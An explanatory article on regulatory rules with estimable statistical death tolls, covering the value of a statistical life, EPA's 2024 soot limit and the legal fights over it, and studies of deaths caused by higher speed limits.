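# Regulatory rules with known statistical death tolls, from speed limits to screening cutoffs

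## What is a statistical death?

A statistical death is a death that a rule will probably cause, or fail to prevent, and whose victim nobody can name in advance. Suppose a government adopts a rule that raises the yearly risk of dying by one in a million for each of ten million people. On average, ten of them will die of it each year, but no one can predict which ten. Governments and health systems regularly adopt such rules. Officials can estimate beforehand how many deaths to expect under different speed limits, standards of evidence for approving drugs, starting ages for cancer screening, or limits on what a health service will pay for a treatment.

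### Statistical and identified lives

The distinction between statistical and identified lives comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's paper on public spending, *The life you save may be your own* (1968). He wrote at the outset that his subject was "not a particular death, but a statistical death". He imagined a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, and predicted that many people would send money for her. He expected hardly anyone to give if the same public heard that Massachusetts hospitals would decline without a sales tax and that a few more patients would die as a result.

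Experiments partly support him. *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki 2018) describes work by Deborah Small and George Loewenstein in which people gave more when the experimenters had already picked the recipient than when they had yet to pick one. The givers knew they would never learn anything else about the person. Philosophers dispute whether this preference is defensible.

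There are degrees between an identified life and a statistical one, depending on what anyone can find out and when. Ex ante means judged by people's prospects, before anyone knows the outcome. Ex post means judged by what in fact happens to them. A patient in a hospital bed is identified ex ante because the official who decides whether to fund her operation can point to her. A worker who dies on a large construction project is usually identifiable only ex post, because the planners expected roughly one death but could not tell in advance who would die.

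Vaccination is a harder case, because after a campaign has reached millions of people, nobody can pick out those who would otherwise have died. Żuradzki gives two possible reasons. There may be a fact about who would have died that doctors cannot discover, or there may be no such fact, because nothing ever settled how the disease would have spread through an unvaccinated population. Żuradzki reserves the word "statistical" for people in the second case, and thinks mass vaccination is a real example of it. Most writers use the word more loosely. For Schelling, a statistical life was the life of someone whose identity the decision-maker does not know when deciding. A higher speed limit causes statistical deaths in this sense, even though the police learn the name of everyone who dies on the road, because they cannot tell which of them would have lived under the old limit.

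Identifiability also depends on how much is known about differences in risk. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, describe each person as entered in two lotteries. The first sets the person's risk, and the second determines whether the person dies. Until someone sees the result of the first lottery, everyone appears to face the same risk and all the lives are statistical. In the example of ten million people and ten deaths, suppose a blood test shows that all the added risk falls on 1,000 people, each with a one in 100 chance of dying. The expected toll is still ten. It would also be ten if the risk fell on twenty people who each had an even chance of dying, but officials could then contact each of them.

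### Computing a toll

The basic arithmetic is one multiplication:

expected deaths = people exposed × change in risk per person

Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, gives the example of a city of a million people where cleaner air cuts each resident's risk of early death by one in 500,000, or 0.0002 percentage points. Across the city, that comes to two lives saved.

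The expected toll is an average, and the actual count will vary from year to year. If deaths among the ten million people happen independently, the yearly count will fall between 4 and 16 in about 96 years out of 100, and a year with no deaths will occur about once in 22,000 years. The variation can be very different if the deaths are not independent. For example, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a single disaster that kills all ten million people also has an expected toll of ten a year, but it would kill nobody in almost every year.

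In practice, the hard part is estimating the change in risk. In 2024, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered its limit on the yearly average of fine particle pollution, or soot (particles less than 2.5 micrometers across), from 12 micrograms per cubic meter of air to 9. Robinson's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* describes the estimates such a rule needs. Analysts first estimate how much new controls will cut emissions, then how that will change the air people breathe, and finally how the change in air will alter their risk of illness and death. For the last step they use a concentration-response function, a curve that relates the amount of a pollutant to the death rate. *Shape of the concentration-response curve linking PM2.5 with all-cause mortality* (2025), from the UK's Committee on the Medical Effects of Air Pollutants (COMEAP), describes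 using these curves to estimate the harm from existing pollution and to predict the gain from reducing it.

If 9,000 people die each year from all causes in a city, and the curve implies that a planned cut in soot will lower the death rate by 1 percent, the estimate is 90 deaths avoided a year. Nobody could identify the 90 afterwards from death certificates, which record heart attacks and strokes rather than soot. When announcing the new limit, EPA (2024) estimated that the move from 12 to 9 would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths across the United States in 2032.

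That number depends on a baseline, the alternative against which the analyst counts a rule's deaths. EPA's (2024) regulatory impact analysis for the rule started from a forecast of 2032 in which every area already met the old limit of 12, though some areas might not have met it by then. EPA therefore credited the old rule with the lives saved by bringing a dirty county down to 12, and the new rule only with those saved by going from 12 to 9. Any baseline is a forecast of a world without the rule and requires guesses about population, economic growth and technology, so an analyst can make a rule look better by choosing a pessimistic forecast.

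The baseline also determines whether statistical deaths count as prevented or added. EPA's limit of 9 prevents up to 4,500 deaths in 2032 compared with the earlier limit of 12, so returning to 12 would add up to 4,500 deaths if 9 is the baseline. In November 2025, under a new administration, EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the limit of 9. The court refused in 2026, in a ruling available as FindLaw's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*, and the limit stayed in force.

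### Deaths added, not prevented, or shifted

Some rules and projects cause additional deaths. Banzhaf describes a 1963 dissertation by Schelling's student Jack Carlson, who noted that building certain dams killed more people than anyone expected their flood control to save. The authorities built them anyway, for the electricity and the irrigated land.

More often, a rule fails to prevent deaths. In December 2020, the EPA reviewed the soot limit and kept it at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. That decision didn't make anyone's air worse, but the agency later estimated that a limit of 12 would mean up to 4,500 more deaths in 2032 than a limit of 9.

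A rule can also shift deaths from one group to another. Żuradzki describes a dispute over AIDS budgets in Africa, where treatment and prevention compete for the same money. More spending on treatment keeps current patients alive, but some people who are healthy today will catch the virus and die because less was spent on prevention. Here too, the description depends on the baseline. A ministry that has always paid for treatment will see a switch to prevention as abandoning its patients, while a ministry with a new budget will see two ways of saving lives, one of which saves more.

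### Margins of error

The average death toll is itself uncertain, apart from chance variation in any particular year. Estimates of how fine particles affect death rates come from studies that follow large groups of people, and even a large group gives only an approximate answer. In a 2018 statement that it has since replaced, COMEAP gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.08 for the relative death rate after a given rise in fine particles. This means the rise increases deaths by 4 to 8 percent, so the high estimate of the toll is double the low one. The committee warned that even this interval left out other uncertainties in interpreting the evidence. A confidence interval mostly reflects chance differences in who was studied, and doesn't account for the possibility that the studies share a flaw.

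*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) describes how EPA used to report uncertainty in death counts. The agency's software produces a range of possible counts as well as a central estimate. For soot, EPA also published two estimates from different studies and told readers not to average them, because nobody knows which is more likely to be right. Published figures for the same rule therefore differ. Robinson gives 2,000 or more deaths averted in 2032, while EPA's announcement gave up to 4,500.

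In January 2026 EPA drew a more drastic conclusion from the uncertainty and stopped putting a money value on the health gains from cutting soot and ozone. The agency told critics it would still consider lives saved when it set limits, Good Morning America reported. Robinson objects that leaving out an uncertain benefit gives the false impression that it is zero, which for soot is about the least likely value. Hubbell and Krupnick add that the document announcing the change had six lines on the uncertainty in industry's costs and still reported those costs in dollars. Hubbell led the team that developed EPA's software, so he is defending his own work. But the complaint about unequal treatment seems right, and doubt about the size of a toll is a reason to publish a range.

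### Why rules with no deaths are rare

Regulators often can't choose a rule that results in no deaths. According to Hubbell and Krupnick, expert panels have supported a straight-line relation between soot and mortality, with no safe threshold. If the panels are right, soot will kill people at a limit of 9 micrograms per cubic meter, and fewer people at a limit of 8. The Clean Air Act requires the limit to provide "an adequate margin of safety", but EPA still has to choose the number. Its outside scientific advisers all wanted a limit below 12, but a majority favored 8 to 10 and a minority favored 10 to 11. Reaching zero would mean dealing with every wood stove, dusty field and restaurant grill in the country, and some people could die of cold if they lost their stoves.

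Strict rules can also cause deaths by using up money. The health or other benefits that people lose because the money wasn't spent elsewhere are called an opportunity cost. In *Death by Regulation*, Broughel and Viscusi (2017) calculate a cutoff for the cost per life saved. They argue that a safety rule above this cutoff probably kills more people than it saves, because those who pay for the rule have less left to spend on their own health and safety. Any such cutoff is rough because it depends on an assumption about what people would have done with the money.

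### Judging a toll

In the ten-million case, each person has, ex ante, one extra chance in a million of dying this year. Ex post, ten people are dead and the rest have lost nothing. The one in a million is the individual risk, which is one person's chance of dying from a given source over a stated period. Individual risks can be very different even when the toll is the same. If ten deaths are expected among ten million drivers and ten among a hundred miners, each driver faces one chance in a million and each miner faces one in ten.

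Cost-benefit analysis expresses a rule's gains and losses in money and compares them. US presidents have required it for major regulations since 1981. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* explains the reasoning behind this comparison. When the gains are larger, the government could charge each beneficiary less than the program is worth to that person and still cover its cost. Analysts count deaths using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Regulators do not always base their decision on the result. EPA did a cost-benefit analysis of its soot limit even though the Clean Air Act forbids the agency to consider cost when setting that limit.

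Knowing who is at risk can change whether a project passes a cost-benefit test. The economist and philosopher John Broome pointed out in 1978 that a project that will kill one unknown person may pass the test, then fail once that person is identified, because no sum would compensate them for certain death. Hammitt and Treich show that this can happen even when no one faces certain death. Their model can be illustrated with two people who each own $100,000, would certainly survive the year without the project, and have no use for money if they die. The project pays each of them $12,000 and carries an average risk of death of 10 percent. If that is all they know, each would accept the risk for $11,111, so the project passes. If they learn that one of them faces a 20 percent risk and the other none, the first requires $25,000 and the second nothing. The average is now $12,500, so the project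 fails. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, but the result changes because the compensation a person requires rises faster than the risk.

Institutions seldom work through all this afresh for each rule, relying instead on a few standard methods. Road and environmental agencies put a price on small risks. Drug regulators and screening programs weigh one kind of error against another, such as approving a harmful drug against delaying a useful one. Health services consider what else their budgets could pay for. Regulators of hazardous sites cap individual risk, however large the total benefit. Vaccine programs offer compensation to the few people they injure, and developers of driverless cars compare the cars with the existing alternative, human drivers.

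## How is a small risk of death priced?

Road and environmental agencies price a risk of death by finding out how much money people give up to avoid it. A dangerous junction might give each of a town's 100,000 residents a one in 100,000 chance of dying this year. If each resident would pay $142 to remove that risk, the town would pay $14.2 million. This is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total a group of people would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death.

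The current official value of a statistical life (VSL) for American roads is $14.2 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this figure for analyses with a 2025 base year. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has risen every year since because the department adjusts it for inflation and real income growth.

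### A rate of exchange

Nobody in the town needs to own $14.2 million. The VSL is a rate at which people trade money for risk, and each resident's rate is the payment divided by the reduction in risk:

$142 ÷ 0.00001 = $14.2 million

A simple model shows what determines the rate. Suppose a woman has wealth *w* and will survive the year with probability *s*. If she lives, her wealth gives her a level of satisfaction, or utility, of *u(w)*. If she dies, it gives her nothing. The most she will pay for a small increase *r* in her chance of survival is the sum *x* that leaves her no better or worse off than before:

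(s + r) × u(w − x) = s × u(w)

When *r* and *x* are small, this becomes

VSL = x ÷ r = u(w) ÷ (s × u′(w))

where *u′(w)* is the extra utility she would get from one more dollar. The top of the fraction is what she loses by dying. The bottom is what she loses by giving up a dollar, which she will miss only if she lives. A richer person has a higher VSL because she has more to lose and misses each dollar less. So does a person in great danger, who may not survive to spend the money anyway.

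The VSL applies only to small risks. At a VSL of $14.2 million, removing a one in ten chance of death would be worth $1.42 million to each resident, and few people could raise that much. An analyst can therefore use the VSL to assess a junction or a soot limit, but not to estimate what a dying patient would pay for a cure.

### Evidence from jobs and surveys

Economists study choices in which people already trade money for risk, mainly in the labor market. Suppose roofers and carpenters have the same skills and hours, but roofers earn $1,420 more a year and their annual risk of dying at work is one in 10,000 higher. Someone who chooses roofing accepts $1,420 for the extra risk, which again gives a VSL of $14.2 million. In practice, researchers compare many workers, adjust for differences such as schooling and experience, and estimate how much of the remaining difference in pay is associated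 with risk. Economists also study what people pay for safer cars and bike helmets, as Hubbell and Krupnick describe.

The other method is to ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk. A survey might describe a safety feature that cuts a driver's yearly risk of death from 10 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000, and ask whether the respondent would buy it at a given price. Surveys can cover risks that wages don't reflect, such as dangers to children. But respondents don't have to spend any money, and many people find such small chances hard to tell apart.

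Studies of real behavior have problems too. One is omitted variables, or influences the analyst has left out. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) demonstrated this with data on American roads in *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*. When they simply compared speeds with deaths, they found almost no relation, probably because drivers slow down when bad weather or roadworks make the road more dangerous. They then used a 1987 federal law that let states raise the limit on rural interstate highways, which changed speeds for reasons unrelated to weather or roadworks. This time they found that speed and deaths were closely linked. Their estimate of the value of the time drivers saved for each extra death went from roughly zero to about $1.5 million in 1997 dollars.

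Estimates based on wages can be biased in a similar way. If roofing is also hotter and dirtier than carpentry, part of the $1,420 compensates for discomfort, and the VSL comes out too high. It comes out too low if the most capable workers can get jobs that are both safe and well paid.

The other problem is selective publication. Ashenfelter and Greenstone treated each of 21 states as a separate study, and the average estimate was $1.14 million per death. Only three states had statistically significant results, the kind that journals prefer, and those three averaged $2.31 million. A reader who saw only those three would have concluded that the VSL was about twice as high, even though a test found no clear evidence that the states differed.

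This exercise used one set of data, and Ashenfelter and Greenstone only suspected that other VSL estimates have the same faults. Hubbell and Krupnick, defending the VSL, point to decades of expert scrutiny and to a 2025 review by the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development that covered 277 studies from 49 countries. If journals selected all those studies in the same way, having more of them doesn't remove the bias, though reviewers can try to correct for it. It seems safest to treat any official VSL as possibly wrong by a factor of two or more, and to check whether an error of that size would change the decision.

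### From deaths to dollars

For the soot limit that EPA set in 2024, Robinson reports costs of about $590 million and benefits of over $22 billion, or roughly $37 in benefits per dollar of cost, based on the lower estimate of 2,000 deaths averted in 2032. EPA's announcement gave net benefits of up to $46 billion and as much as $77 in health benefits per dollar of cost, based on the higher estimate of up to 4,500 deaths averted.

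Most of the estimated dollar benefit comes from multiplying the number of deaths prevented by the value of a statistical life (VSL). At the transport department's VSL of $14.2 million, preventing 2,000 deaths would be worth $28 billion, and preventing 4,500 would be worth $64 billion. EPA's totals are lower because it used its own VSL and reported the results in an earlier year's dollars. Its totals also include benefits other than lives saved, such as preventing up to 290,000 lost working days.

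At $590 million for 2,000 deaths, the rule costs $295,000 per death prevented, so it passes a cost-benefit test at any VSL above that. Ashenfelter and Greenstone's figure of $1.5 million is about five times as high, even before adjusting for inflation.

The Clean Air Act doesn't let EPA choose this limit by comparing costs and benefits. If it did, EPA would have considered 8 micrograms per cubic meter, then 7, and stopped when the next reduction cost more than it was worth. Instead, the head of the agency chose 9 by "placing the most weight on the strongest available evidence" about harm to health, and the dollar figures went into the supporting analysis and the press release.

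### Where the law lets the sums decide

The Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that EPA may not consider cost when it sets air quality limits. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a law firm advisory, explains that most other parts of the Clean Air Act also keep the value of a statistical life (VSL) out of the decision. For new factories and power plants, EPA looks for the best proven way to cut emissions, taking its cost into account. For cars, it considers what technology can achieve and how much time and money manufacturers need. EPA does not have to show in either case that the health gains are worth more than the controls cost.

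The requirement to weigh a rule's costs against its benefits comes from the White House. In 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies, as far as the law allowed, not to regulate unless the benefits to society outweighed the costs. President Clinton replaced that order in 1993 but kept the cost-benefit analysis and the White House review. White House officials can delay a rule or send it back if they dislike the analysis. Nobody can sue to enforce these orders, however, because they govern only the executive branch's internal business.

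Congress requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates products such as toys and furniture, to weigh costs and benefits for many of its rules. In 2023 a federal appeals court struck down the CPSC's rule on window blind cords partly because of mistakes in the cost-benefit arithmetic. Congress has waived the requirement when it wanted quick action, as it did for rules on the small batteries that children swallow.

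### Age

In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) told its analysts to test their results with a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $26 million for children, twice the adult value. A rule that costs $200 million and prevents ten children's deaths would fail a cost-benefit test at the adult value, which puts the benefit at $130 million, but pass at the child value, which puts it at $260 million.

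The CPSC withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026, and went back to a single value for all ages. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it objected that the doubling rested on only four surveys, half of them from outside the United States, and that these had asked about deaths from illnesses such as cancer, not from dangerous products. It also objected that the value of reducing a person's risk would halve on their 18th birthday. Robinson, who had co-written some of the research behind the proposal, had made the same point about age 18 in 2023 and warned that the size of any difference between children and adults was uncertain. The CPSC added that a flat doubling could look like a way to inflate benefits and justify rules it already favored.

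These are good reasons to reject that particular number, but age may still be relevant. A child who avoids a fatal accident may gain 70 years, while an 80-year-old may gain eight. One alternative is to price each year of life. If $14.2 million is the right value for someone with 40 years left, each year is worth $355,000, and the value for someone with ten years left is $3.55 million.

In 2003, EPA tried a lower value for people over 65 in its analysis of an air pollution plan called Clear Skies. The public outcry over this "senior discount" was so strong that federal agencies have avoided the idea since. Age matters a great deal in valuing soot limits because most of the people soot kills are old. The 2024 limit would still pass a cost-benefit test at $3.55 million a death, but a rule with a narrower margin might not. By using a single value, agencies avoid telling older people that their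 lives count for less, but they also treat eight extra years and 70 extra years as equal benefits.

### Income

Income raises the same kind of problem. Suppose people in a rich district would each pay $400 to remove a one in 100,000 risk of death, and people in a poor district would pay $50. If analysts used each group's own VSL, a death in the rich district would count for $40 million and one in the poor district for $5 million. Agencies avoid this by applying a national average to everyone, though the transport department raises its VSL as the country gets richer.

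Valuing safety at the national average helps poor people when somebody else pays for it, but can hurt them when they pay themselves. If a rule adds $142 to everyone's water bill to remove that one in 100,000 risk, it passes a cost-benefit test at the national average, but residents of the poor district have to pay $142 for something worth $50 to them.

Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, proposes measuring a policy by its effect on people's lifetime well-being instead of by willingness to pay. Adler replaces the VSL with the social value of risk reduction, which is the improvement in the overall well-being score when one person's risk falls by a small amount. In the model above, a utilitarian, who adds up everyone's well-being equally, would keep the fraction's numerator and drop its denominator. If two people would lose equally from dying, but an extra dollar matters four times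 as much to the poorer one, the richer person's VSL is about four times as high, while the social value of reducing either person's risk is the same. Costs must also be measured by their effect on well-being, so a $142 charge counts for more when a poor person pays it.

Adler also considers prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. This view favors the young, because a person who dies early has had less life. Suppose that well-being equals years lived and that everyone who avoids the risk lives to 80. Saving a 20-year-old then adds 60 years, six times as many as saving a 70-year-old. A prioritarian who scores each life by the square root of its length would value saving the 20-year-old nearly eight times as much as saving the 70-year-old.

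This approach directly addresses the unfairness of letting the rich count for more. But it requires officials to compare people's well-being and decide how much extra weight to give the worse off. It would also be much harder to win political support for its treatment of age. The CPSC abandoned a two-to-one ratio between children and adults, and even the utilitarian version gives a six-to-one ratio between a young adult and an old one in the simple example above.

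### EPA stops pricing deaths from soot and ozone

In January 2026, EPA decided to stop putting a money value on the health gains from cutting soot and ozone, and it included the decision in a routine rule on gas turbines. EPA expected the rule to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by only 15 to 296 tons in 2032, and the law firm Arnold & Porter stresses that the agency had not used a cost-benefit test to set the turbine limits. But EPA's reasons for no longer valuing these health gains would apply to almost every air rule.

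EPA mainly argued that single estimates had led the public to think the effects were better understood than they were. It would report tons of pollution, without dollar values, until it was confident enough in its models. In a report for the research institute Resources for the Future, Hubbell and Krupnick reply that EPA had done more than publish ranges. In the 2000s, on the advice of the National Academies, it surveyed experts about the link between soot and death and used their answers in dozens of analyses. Robinson adds that a figure in tons is almost useless for judging harm to health, because the harm depends on who breathes the pollution and what it does to them.

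EPA also questioned whether to count any benefit from cleaning air that already meets the national limit. On that view, lowering soot from 8.9 to 8 micrograms would do no measurable good, because the limit is 9. Hubbell and Krupnick point out that the limit is a policy choice, and that EPA described evidence of deaths with no safe threshold in its 2024 rule. In the same rule, EPA acknowledged more uncertainty below about 8 micrograms, which would justify wider margins of error for very clean air.

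EPA's remaining complaint was about rules that target another pollutant but also reduce soot. Lives saved by these incidental reductions had accounted for most or all of the benefits of many air rules. Hubbell and Krupnick answer that analysts should count every effect, good or bad, intended or not. For instance, EPA's 2010 analysis of a rule for cement plants included the harm from the extra carbon dioxide that the rule's pollution controls would cause.

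Hubbell and Krupnick have the stronger argument on most of these points. EPA has a point about presentation, since its 2024 announcement led with 4,500 deaths and $46 billion when its other estimate was half as large. But the agency could have fixed that by announcing both estimates.

The courts have since made it harder to bring costs into the soot limit. EPA asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the agency's own limit of 9, arguing among other things that it should have considered costs before revising the old one. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, reports that the judges unanimously disagreed on June 26, 2026, holding that the ban on considering cost applies to revising a limit as well as to setting one. Silva (2026), in *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*, reports that in July a federal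 court in California found that EPA had broken the law by failing to put the limit into effect, and gave the agency until early 2027 to name the areas that exceed the limit.

Twenty-five states and several business groups asked the Supreme Court on August 28 to take the case, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026). The Office of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* asks the justices to decide whether EPA may consider costs when it chooses to revise a limit ahead of the usual five-year schedule. If they rule that it may while EPA's policy stands, the agency could consider the dollar cost of a tighter limit but would have no dollar value for the lives the limit would save.

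EPA has also repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, in February 2026, and for power plants, in September. Both would also have reduced soot and ozone. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, co-written by Hubbell and published in November, estimates that these repeals and a planned weakening of other vehicle standards will cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. It values the health benefits lost through the power plant repeal at more than twice what EPA expects that repeal to save. Any forecast to 2050 depends heavily on guesses about things like electricity demand, but EPA's new policy puts no price on these health effects.

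### Lives without a price

Many people object to pricing risks of death because they believe lives have no price. Arnold & Porter suggest that Congress may have kept cost-benefit tests out of the Clean Air Act because society recoils from pricing health and life. Hubbell and Krupnick respond that the VSL is "emphatically not the value of a human life" and measures only what people pay for small reductions in risk. They are right, but this won't satisfy the objectors, because an analyst still multiplies the VSL by a number of deaths and compares the result with an industry's costs. If the rule fails that test, some people will die who would otherwise have lived.

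Officials who refuse to state a price for preventing a death still act on one. On EPA's later estimates, for example, its 2020 decision to keep the soot limit at 12 micrograms per cubic meter made sense only if preventing a death was worth less than $295,000. Unstated prices also tend to vary from one rule to the next, so people die who could have been saved with the same money, and nobody will notice this without working out the prices. If one agency spends $50 million for each death it prevents while another turns down a measure that would prevent deaths for $1 million each, moving $50 million from the first to the second could save 50 people instead of one.

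A law that forbids weighing deaths against costs can leave hazards unregulated. In 1970 Congress told EPA, through the Clean Air Act, to limit hazardous pollutants, such as those that cause cancer, with "an ample margin of safety". For many of these chemicals, the only limit that seemed to qualify was zero. EPA found this so unworkable that by 1990 it had issued only eight standards, leaving most of these chemicals without a federal limit. That year Congress told EPA to require the best available controls instead.

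The objector can answer that a price worked out afterwards may not reflect what anyone thought a life was worth. When EPA kept the limit at 12, it said that the existing standard already protected public health. Officials who believed that may have valued lives highly but doubted that a lower limit would save many. An implied price combines what people value with what they believe about the facts. Ashenfelter and Greenstone recognized this when they inferred a price from states' decisions to raise speed limits. They had to assume that legislators knew more people would die, which they thought reasonable because a widely circulated 1984 National Research Council report had summarized the evidence.

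## How many deaths does a higher speed limit cause?

On American freeways, each 5 mph added to the speed limit is associated with about 8 percent more deaths per mile driven, and some studies find an increase twice as large. On town streets, deaths are so rare that researchers can learn little from a single year's count and have to rely mostly on injuries.

### How authorities choose a limit

Many American traffic engineers measure speeds on a road in light traffic and set the limit near the speed that 85 percent of drivers stay at or below. They reason that most drivers judge a road sensibly, and that a much lower limit would turn ordinary people into offenders.

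But drivers respond to the limit. In *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* (2015), van Benthem found that when western states raised their limits by 10 mph, average speeds rose by 3 to 4 mph, and the speed that 85 percent of drivers stay at or below rose by about as much. Suppose that speed is 65 mph on a road with a limit of 55. If engineers raise the limit to 65, it will rise to about 68 or 69, and the next survey will seem to justify another increase.

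In injury-based methods, engineers identify which crashes are possible on a road and choose a speed at which people usually survive them. This leads to limits of about 20 mph where cars mix with pedestrians, and much higher limits on freeways, where barriers separate opposing traffic and nobody walks. Travel time matters little in this approach but a great deal in a cost-benefit analysis, because the analyst weighs the monetary value of the hours saved at each possible limit against the cost of crashes, fuel and pollution.

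Congress imposed a national maximum speed limit of 55 mph in 1974 to save oil, not to improve safety. A National Research Council committee later estimated that the limit had prevented 3,000 to 5,000 deaths in its first year and was still preventing 2,000 to 4,000 a year in 1983 (Farmer, 2019, *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*).

### Why a little speed matters so much

Suppose two cars are side by side, one doing 20 mph and the other 30, when a child steps out ahead. Both drivers take a second to react and then brake hard, losing 7 meters per second of speed every second. The slower car stops after about 15 meters. When the faster car reaches that spot, it has barely begun to brake and is still doing about 28 mph. Extra speed also makes each crash worse, because the energy of a moving car rises with the square of its speed.

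The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson summarized the combined effect in what road engineers call the power model:

fatal crashes after = fatal crashes before × (new average speed ÷ old average speed)⁴

For all crashes that injure someone, the exponent is 2 instead of 4. If average speed falls from 80 to 78 kilometers per hour, the ratio is 0.975. Its fourth power is 0.904, so fatal crashes fall by 9.6 percent. Its square is 0.951, so injury crashes fall by about 5 percent. Auckland Transport's *It's simple* (2021) used these two figures to argue for lower speed limits in Auckland.

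Nilsson's exponents are averages from many before-and-after comparisons, and later estimates tend to be lower for town streets. The formula uses the speeds people drive, not the posted limit. If a state raises a limit from 55 to 65 mph and average speed rises from 60 to 63.5 mph, the formula gives about 25 percent more fatal crashes.

### The American toll

In 1987, Congress let states raise the limit on rural interstates to 65 mph, and at the end of 1995 it abolished the national maximum. By 2019, 41 states had limits of 70 mph or more, and some roads in Texas had a limit of 85 mph.

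Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by car insurers, compared yearly deaths per mile driven in each state from 1993 to 2017. He adjusted for the long-term decline in deaths, unemployment, the share of young people and seat belt use. Each 5 mph increase in a state's maximum speed limit was associated with 8.5 percent more deaths per mile on interstates and freeways (confidence interval 5.5 to 11.5 percent) and 2.8 percent more on other roads (0.9 to 4.7 percent). Farmer estimated that if every state had kept its 1993 maximum, 36,760 fewer people would have died over the 25 years, or 3.8 percent of all road deaths, including 1,934 fewer in 2017.

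An estimated 23,122 of those deaths were on roads other than freeways, where the evidence is weaker. Farmer used only the highest limit in each state, which normally applies to freeways. When Texas allowed 85 mph on a few roads, he treated this as a change for the whole state, including streets where the limit stayed at 30 mph. Drivers who get used to high speeds on the freeway may well drive faster elsewhere too. But states that raised their limits may also have differed in road repairs, traffic laws or safety campaigns, and Farmer had no consistent data on those. The estimate of 13,638 extra deaths on freeways is more reliable. His method could also miss some deaths because it leaves out limit increases on slower roads.

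Two economists, Charles Lave and Patrick Elias, argued in 1994 that higher speed limits on interstates saved lives overall because police could move to more dangerous roads. They estimated that the risk of death across all roads fell by 3 to 5 percent. Critics at Farmer's institute replied that rural interstates account for so few deaths that an increase there could easily go unnoticed in the total. Farmer's figure for other roads, though weak evidence, also counts against Lave and Elias's argument, since extra policing should have made those roads safer.

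### What the saved time was worth

The 1987 law gives cleaner evidence because economists could compare rural interstates where the limit rose with similar ones in seven northeastern states that kept it at 55 mph. Ashenfelter and Greenstone found that average speeds rose by about 2.5 mph (an earlier version of their paper gave 2 mph) and death rates by about 35 percent. In the 21 states with complete data, travelers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average wage, a little over $12 an hour, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars.

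If a state's legislators understood this trade and cared only about time and deaths, then by accepting it they valued preventing a death at no more than $1.54 million. Ashenfelter and Greenstone put the sampling error at about a third, so the true ceiling could plausibly be between $0.5 million and $2.5 million. The $1.54 million estimate is about $3 million in today's money, roughly a fifth of the value of a statistical life that the transport department now uses.

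At 16 waking hours a day, 125,000 hours is about 21 years of waking life. Someone who dies in a crash at 40, and would otherwise have lived to 80, loses 40 years, nearly twice as much.

Van Benthem studied the same change in California, Oregon and Washington and found that its costs to society were two to seven times its benefits. He compared rural interstates with other highways in the same state, rather than with highways in other states. A 10 mph increase in the limit led to 9 to 15 percent more crashes and 34 to 60 percent more fatal ones. He also counted costs that Ashenfelter and Greenstone had left out, such as fuel, nonfatal injuries, climate damage and air pollution. Near the affected freeways, for example, the rate of fetal deaths late in pregnancy was 9 percent higher. He estimated that the best limit was slightly below 55 mph.

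Many drivers nevertheless gained. A driver choosing a speed weighs the time saved against fuel and the risk of getting hurt, but has little reason to count injuries to people in other cars or the health of those who live nearby. By van Benthem's estimates, driving faster benefits any driver whose own value of a statistical life is $6.0 million or less, but it benefits society as a whole only if that value is at most $0.9 million, or $2.0 million if the uncertain effects of pollution on adults are left out. Someone with a value of $4 million would choose to drive faster, yet could be better off under a lower limit that slowed everyone down.

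Both studies imply that the higher limit was worthwhile only if preventing a death was worth about $2 million or less. Ashenfelter and Greenstone treat the states' decisions as evidence of what the public would pay to prevent a death, while van Benthem considers the decisions a mistake. His reading seems more plausible, since a legislature that listens mainly to drivers will hear more about lost time than about exhaust fumes.

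His numbers have weak points, though. California had destroyed its old crash records, so the crash estimates come from only two states, and Oregon's rural interstates had averaged just 24 fatal crashes a year before the change. Cars also pollute much less now than in 1987. Farmer's freeway figure, applied twice for a 10 mph increase, gives about 18 percent more deaths, half of what Ashenfelter and Greenstone found. Part of the gap may be because Farmer included urban freeways, where the limit often stayed below the state's maximum. The power model's 25 percent lies between the two estimates.

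### New Zealand lowers its limits and raises them again

In 2020 New Zealand began lowering speed limits on many roads as part of Road to Zero, a strategy to cut deaths and serious injuries by 40 percent by 2030. A 2022 rule made it easier for councils and the national transport agency, NZTA, to lower limits over whole areas. Officials expected a 14 percent cut from lower limits, cameras and safer roads together.

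A new government took office in 2023 and replaced that rule the next year. Authorities had to restore many of the old limits by July 2025. Ministers said the lower limits had slowed the economy and had been introduced despite public opposition.

Government officials expected more deaths. The Ministry of Transport wrote in its impact statement for the new rule that where average speed increases, "the risk of fatal and serious crashes also increases". It said it could not assess the costs and benefits, either nationally or for individual roads. The minister had also limited the options to keeping or replacing the 2022 rule. The new rule requires councils that want to change a limit to consider the economic effects, including travel time, but the government had no such analysis of its own decision to restore the old limits.

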